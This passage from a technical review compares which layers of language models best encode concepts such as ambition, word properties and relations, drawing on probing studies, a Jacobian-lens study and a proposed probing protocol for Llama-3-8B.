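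Comparing the best intermediate layer with the last layer favors the intermediate layers, because the best is picked from many. If 32 layers were equally good, the last would come first only once in 32 times. An intermediate layer winning nearly every task is therefore weak evidence that the last layer is worse, but chance can't explain a gap of 16 points. Clustering also makes the last layer look worse than a probe would, because it compares the vectors directly, so a large shared component or a few extreme coordinates can distort the result. The Toronto probes showed no drop for ambition between the middle and the last layer of Llama-3-8B.

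Vector length may also affect the explanation that Skean and colleagues give for their result. They measure how compressed a text's hidden states are with an entropy, computed from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of products between the token vectors:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

In models that predict the next token, this entropy falls in the middle layers, and they suggest that a good layer balances compression against keeping information. But in a 200-token text whose start token has a vector 200 times as long as the others, that token accounts for at least 99.5 per cent of the total squared length. The entropy is then at most 0.06 out of a possible 5.3, however varied the other 199 vectors are. Unless one removes or rescales such start-token vectors, part of the compression could come from a single token that carries no information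 about the text.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same benchmark but found that scores on classification, retrieval and similarity rose from the early to the middle layers, fell, and recovered near the top, rather than peaking once in the middle. For models adapted to produce text embeddings, scores typically peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last.

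Pooling probably explains some of the disagreement. In the 25 models that Batra and colleagues studied, averages over all positions peaked in the first third of the network in 61 per cent of runs. Readouts from BERT's summary position, a special token that can attend to the whole text, peaked late in 67 per cent. An average includes the evidence in single words from the early layers, but a single position contains that evidence only after attention has moved it there. The last layer was best in 23.5 per cent of the encoder tests, so it is a poor default but sometimes the right choice.

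### Words early, relations later

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B very short texts and trained a probe on the residual stream at each of its 28 layers. He varied how much information the probe had to combine.

| What the probe predicted | Example | Layers with the highest accuracy | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
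| Whether an object has a property | "An apple": is it edible? | 2–7 | 7–25% |
| Whether two things belong together | "A church and organ" | 8–12 | 29–43% |
| Whether a four-part analogy is valid | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 | 36–54% |

One test of relations was especially careful. The probe had to predict whether an animal would eat a food, and Bogdan trained it on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse. Because each food changes its label between the two groups, the probe couldn't succeed by remembering foods. Accuracy peaked around layer 10. Some of the other datasets were tiny, with 60 word pairs or 50 analogies, so the exact layers are uncertain. (Bogdan also reads the vectors entering each layer, so his layer 10 may be another paper's layer 9.)

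The best layer for measuring ambition should also depend on whether a text uses words associated with ambition or only implies it. An early layer might work best for a text full of words like "promotion", while a later layer might work best for a text about an assistant who wants the manager's job. The best single layer for ambition would then depend on the mix of texts in the dataset.

Bogdan also moved the reading position by adding about 100 words of filler after each text and reading the last filler word. The peaks moved to deeper layers, although the question was the same. The information had to travel to the new position, and the deep layers may have been carrying a simple fact about two words without making it more abstract. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, relations and analogies had two peaks, at layers 12–16 and 25–33, with a dip between them. None of the tests on the small model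 produced this pattern, but two models are too few to attribute the difference to size alone.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, studied single words on a much larger scale. They predicted 58 properties of words, from frequency and pleasantness to the time people need to recognise them, from every layer of ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each combination, they trained ridge regressions on samples of 4,000 words and tested them on words left out of training. To summarise a profile, they used its centre of mass. With $\Delta_l$ for how far layer $l$ scores above the worst of the $L$ layers, this is

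$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_l (l/L)\,\Delta_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l}$$

In a four-layer model with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the centre of mass is at 68 per cent of the depth and the peak is at 75 per cent. When a profile is nearly flat, a little noise can move the peak across half the network while barely moving the centre of mass.

Frequency and similar properties peaked in earlier layers, and emotional, sensory and social ones in later layers. The models partly agreed on this order, with correlations above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. This fits Bogdan's results only loosely. All 58 properties belong to single words, so even properties that involve no relation between words can peak at different depths.

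Scores also depended on the context in which the pair measured each word: alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", or as an average over 50 web sentences. The web average gave the best scores, whereas Schiekiera and colleagues found it the worst of their four contexts. The pair tested against human ratings, and Schiekiera and colleagues against the models' own choices between isolated nouns. Scores for words read alone peaked more sharply and in later layers. In context, scores stayed at 80 to 90 per cent of the maximum through much of the network, so choosing a slightly wrong layer lowers the score only a little.

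### A peak depends on the score

Tikhomirova and Wulff report that the final layer was not the best for any combination of model and property. They compared layers by selectivity, here the probe's $R^2$ (the share of variance it predicts on new words) minus its $R^2$ after shuffling the ratings. The shuffled $R^2$ measures only how badly the probe overfits. It ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting it raised the selectivity score.

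Selectivity, the $R^2$ with real ratings minus the $R^2$ with shuffled ones, can favour a layer that predicts the ratings less well. Suppose one layer has an $R^2$ of 0.50 with real ratings and −0.10 with shuffled ones, while another has 0.55 and −0.01. The first has the higher selectivity, 0.60 against 0.56, although the second predicts the ratings better. This seems to matter in practice. In the encoder models, the last fifth of the layers contained 7 per cent of the best layers by selectivity and 30 per cent by plain $R^2$. In the decoder models, which include the GPT-like ones, it contained less than 1 per cent by either score, so the evidence against using their last layers doesn't depend on selectivity.

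Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, uses a score that needs no probe. At each layer, he takes the distance between the mean hidden states of texts with and without a concept and divides it by the typical spread within the two groups:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A - \bar h_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Scaling all the vectors by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, so it is safer to compare across layers than the raw distance. But the score treats all spread as noise, including spread that a probe would ignore. In the earlier clustering example, the groups differ in ambition by 2 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5, and subject matter varies on another coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, so the score is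 0.20. If a later layer reduced the subject coordinate's standard deviation to 1, the score would rise to 1.79, but a linear probe would separate the groups no better than before. Henry acknowledges that two layers with equal scores can differ in how separable their groups are.

He applies this to seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, in 35 models, using 250 pairs of texts per concept and measuring at the last token. He divides each curve at its low points into what he calls concept allocation zones and finds an average of 2.20 zones per concept and model. The method partly builds in the result that concepts form over a range of layers, because the zones always cover the whole network. The number of peaks is the empirical part, but it depends on the thresholds, which allow a dip of just 3 per cent of the highest peak to separate two zones.

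In GPT-2 XL, negation peaked at 27 per cent of the depth and credibility at 94 per cent, with the same position and score, so the peak's depth can vary widely with the kind of concept. But the order of the seven concepts was hardly consistent across 29 models. The median rank correlation with the average order was 0.05 when Henry placed each concept at its most prominent zone and 0.43 when he used its tallest peak. The preprint's second version, from August 2026, withdraws the first version's claim of a consistent order and reports that none of its seven predictions held up. One AI model wrote all the texts, and the pairs for moral valence mostly contrast good with bad instead of testing whether the concept is present.

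The last token may also be the wrong position to measure. Henry cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which harmfulness was readable at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the last of the tokens that follow it. A profile from one fixed position can miss a concept that is readable a few tokens earlier.

### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

If a probe finds ambition at layer 10, it is natural to apply the same weights at layer 20. The residual stream seems to invite this, because each block only adds to it:

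$$w \cdot h^{(20)} = w \cdot h^{(10)} + w \cdot (\text{additions in layers 11 to 20})$$

The old score is still in the sum, but nothing prevents the second term from cancelling it or drowning it in noise.

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt objects more generally that adding a vector $v$ to the state at layer 10 doesn't simply change the state at layer 20 by $v$, because every later block responds nonlinearly to its changed input. Any hidden state can be written as a sum of contributions from earlier layers, but this is uninformative because it also holds for a network without residual connections, with a weight of 1 on the most recent layer and 0 on the rest. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works in practice and suggests that residual connections may make functions that behave this way easier to learn. But he argues that experiments have to show that it works,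 since the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

Henry's results are a reason for caution when comparing layers. In 34 cases with a shallow and a deep peak, he compared the direction from one group's mean to the other's at the two peaks. The average cosine similarity for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, against about 0.02 for random directions. These results don't show whether there are two separate directions or one that turns gradually. Gradual turning could explain the low similarities, since two directions with a cosine of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, and five such steps in the same plane make about a right angle.

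For probe weights, a low cosine is even harder to interpret. If two coordinates both track ambition, one probe may use the first and another the second, so their weights are at right angles even though either probe works at both layers. A better test is to train a probe at each layer and score it at every layer, which for Llama gives a 33 by 33 table. Centring each layer first and scoring with AUC prevents a shift in the mean from counting as a failure. If the layer-10 probe fails at layer 20 but a probe trained at layer 20 succeeds, the concept is still readable there but its direction has changed.

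One can also fit a translation between layers. The Anthropic study behind the *J-Space* article, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), does this with a Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how small changes in the hidden state affect the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averages the effects over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix $J_l$ that replaces all the remaining layers:

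$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns a final state into a score for each vocabulary token, so the Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_l$ and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. *J-Space* shows the difference in a small reproduction on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. Given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spider" is the top word in the Jacobian lens at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows it only after layer 26.

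In the Claude models of the Anthropic study, the word lists were noisy through roughly the first third of the network. In the intermediate layers, they showed coherent concepts that were in neither the prompt nor the output, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token. The study describes the intermediate content as available for the model to report and reason with, which is a narrower property than concept content. A noisy list at an early layer doesn't mean that the concept is missing, since a probe on Llama-3-8B identifies ambition with 81 per cent accuracy after one layer. The average effect of all the remaining layers may also be a poor guide to their effect on a particular text, and the basic lens has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name.

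### A protocol for one model

The following procedure compares averaged embeddings with every layer of Llama-3-8B, using the 11,854 ambition texts as an example.

1. Split the texts into 70 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing. Keep both texts of a pair in the same part, because they share a template.
2. Run the model once on each text without a prompt. At all 33 depths, save the mean over positions, leaving out the start token, and the last position. Take the last layer's output before the final normalisation. At two bytes per number, this comes to about 6.4 gigabytes.
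3. Centre and rescale each set of vectors with statistics from the training texts.
4. Train the same kind of linear probe on each set, with the same list of penalties and the same number of random starts. Choose each penalty on the validation texts.
5. Choose one layer between 1 and 32 for the mean and one for the last position, again on the validation texts. With 1,185 of them, the standard error is about 0.8 points at 91 per cent accuracy, so several neighboring layers will probably be tied. Take the earliest of these, which is the cheapest to compute.
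6. Score the test texts once. Report the averaged embeddings, the chosen mean and the chosen last position. Plot all the other layers too, but don't choose a new winner from the plot.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with shuffled training and validation labels. Test accuracy against the real labels should be close to 50 per cent, even though the best validation score may look better than chance.

The main result is the difference between the averaged embeddings and the chosen mean. Both probes score the same texts, so the texts that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number that only the hidden-state probe gets right and $c$ the number that only the baseline gets right, out of $n$ texts. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

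$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With invented counts of 190 and 95 among 2,370 texts, the hidden states lead by 4.0 points with a standard error of 0.7. The formula treats the texts as independent, but they come in pairs, so it is safer to resample whole pairs with replacement a few thousand times and measure how much the difference varies.

To get a result in bits, one can fit a codebook of 64 codes per layer to the training texts and count the codes on the test texts. The upward bias should then be nearly the same at every layer if the layers use similar numbers of codes. Scoring each layer's probe at the other layers and combining the layers require no further passes through the model. Testing texts with shuffled words requires a second pass, but it is the only one of these additions that can show whether the lead depends on word order.
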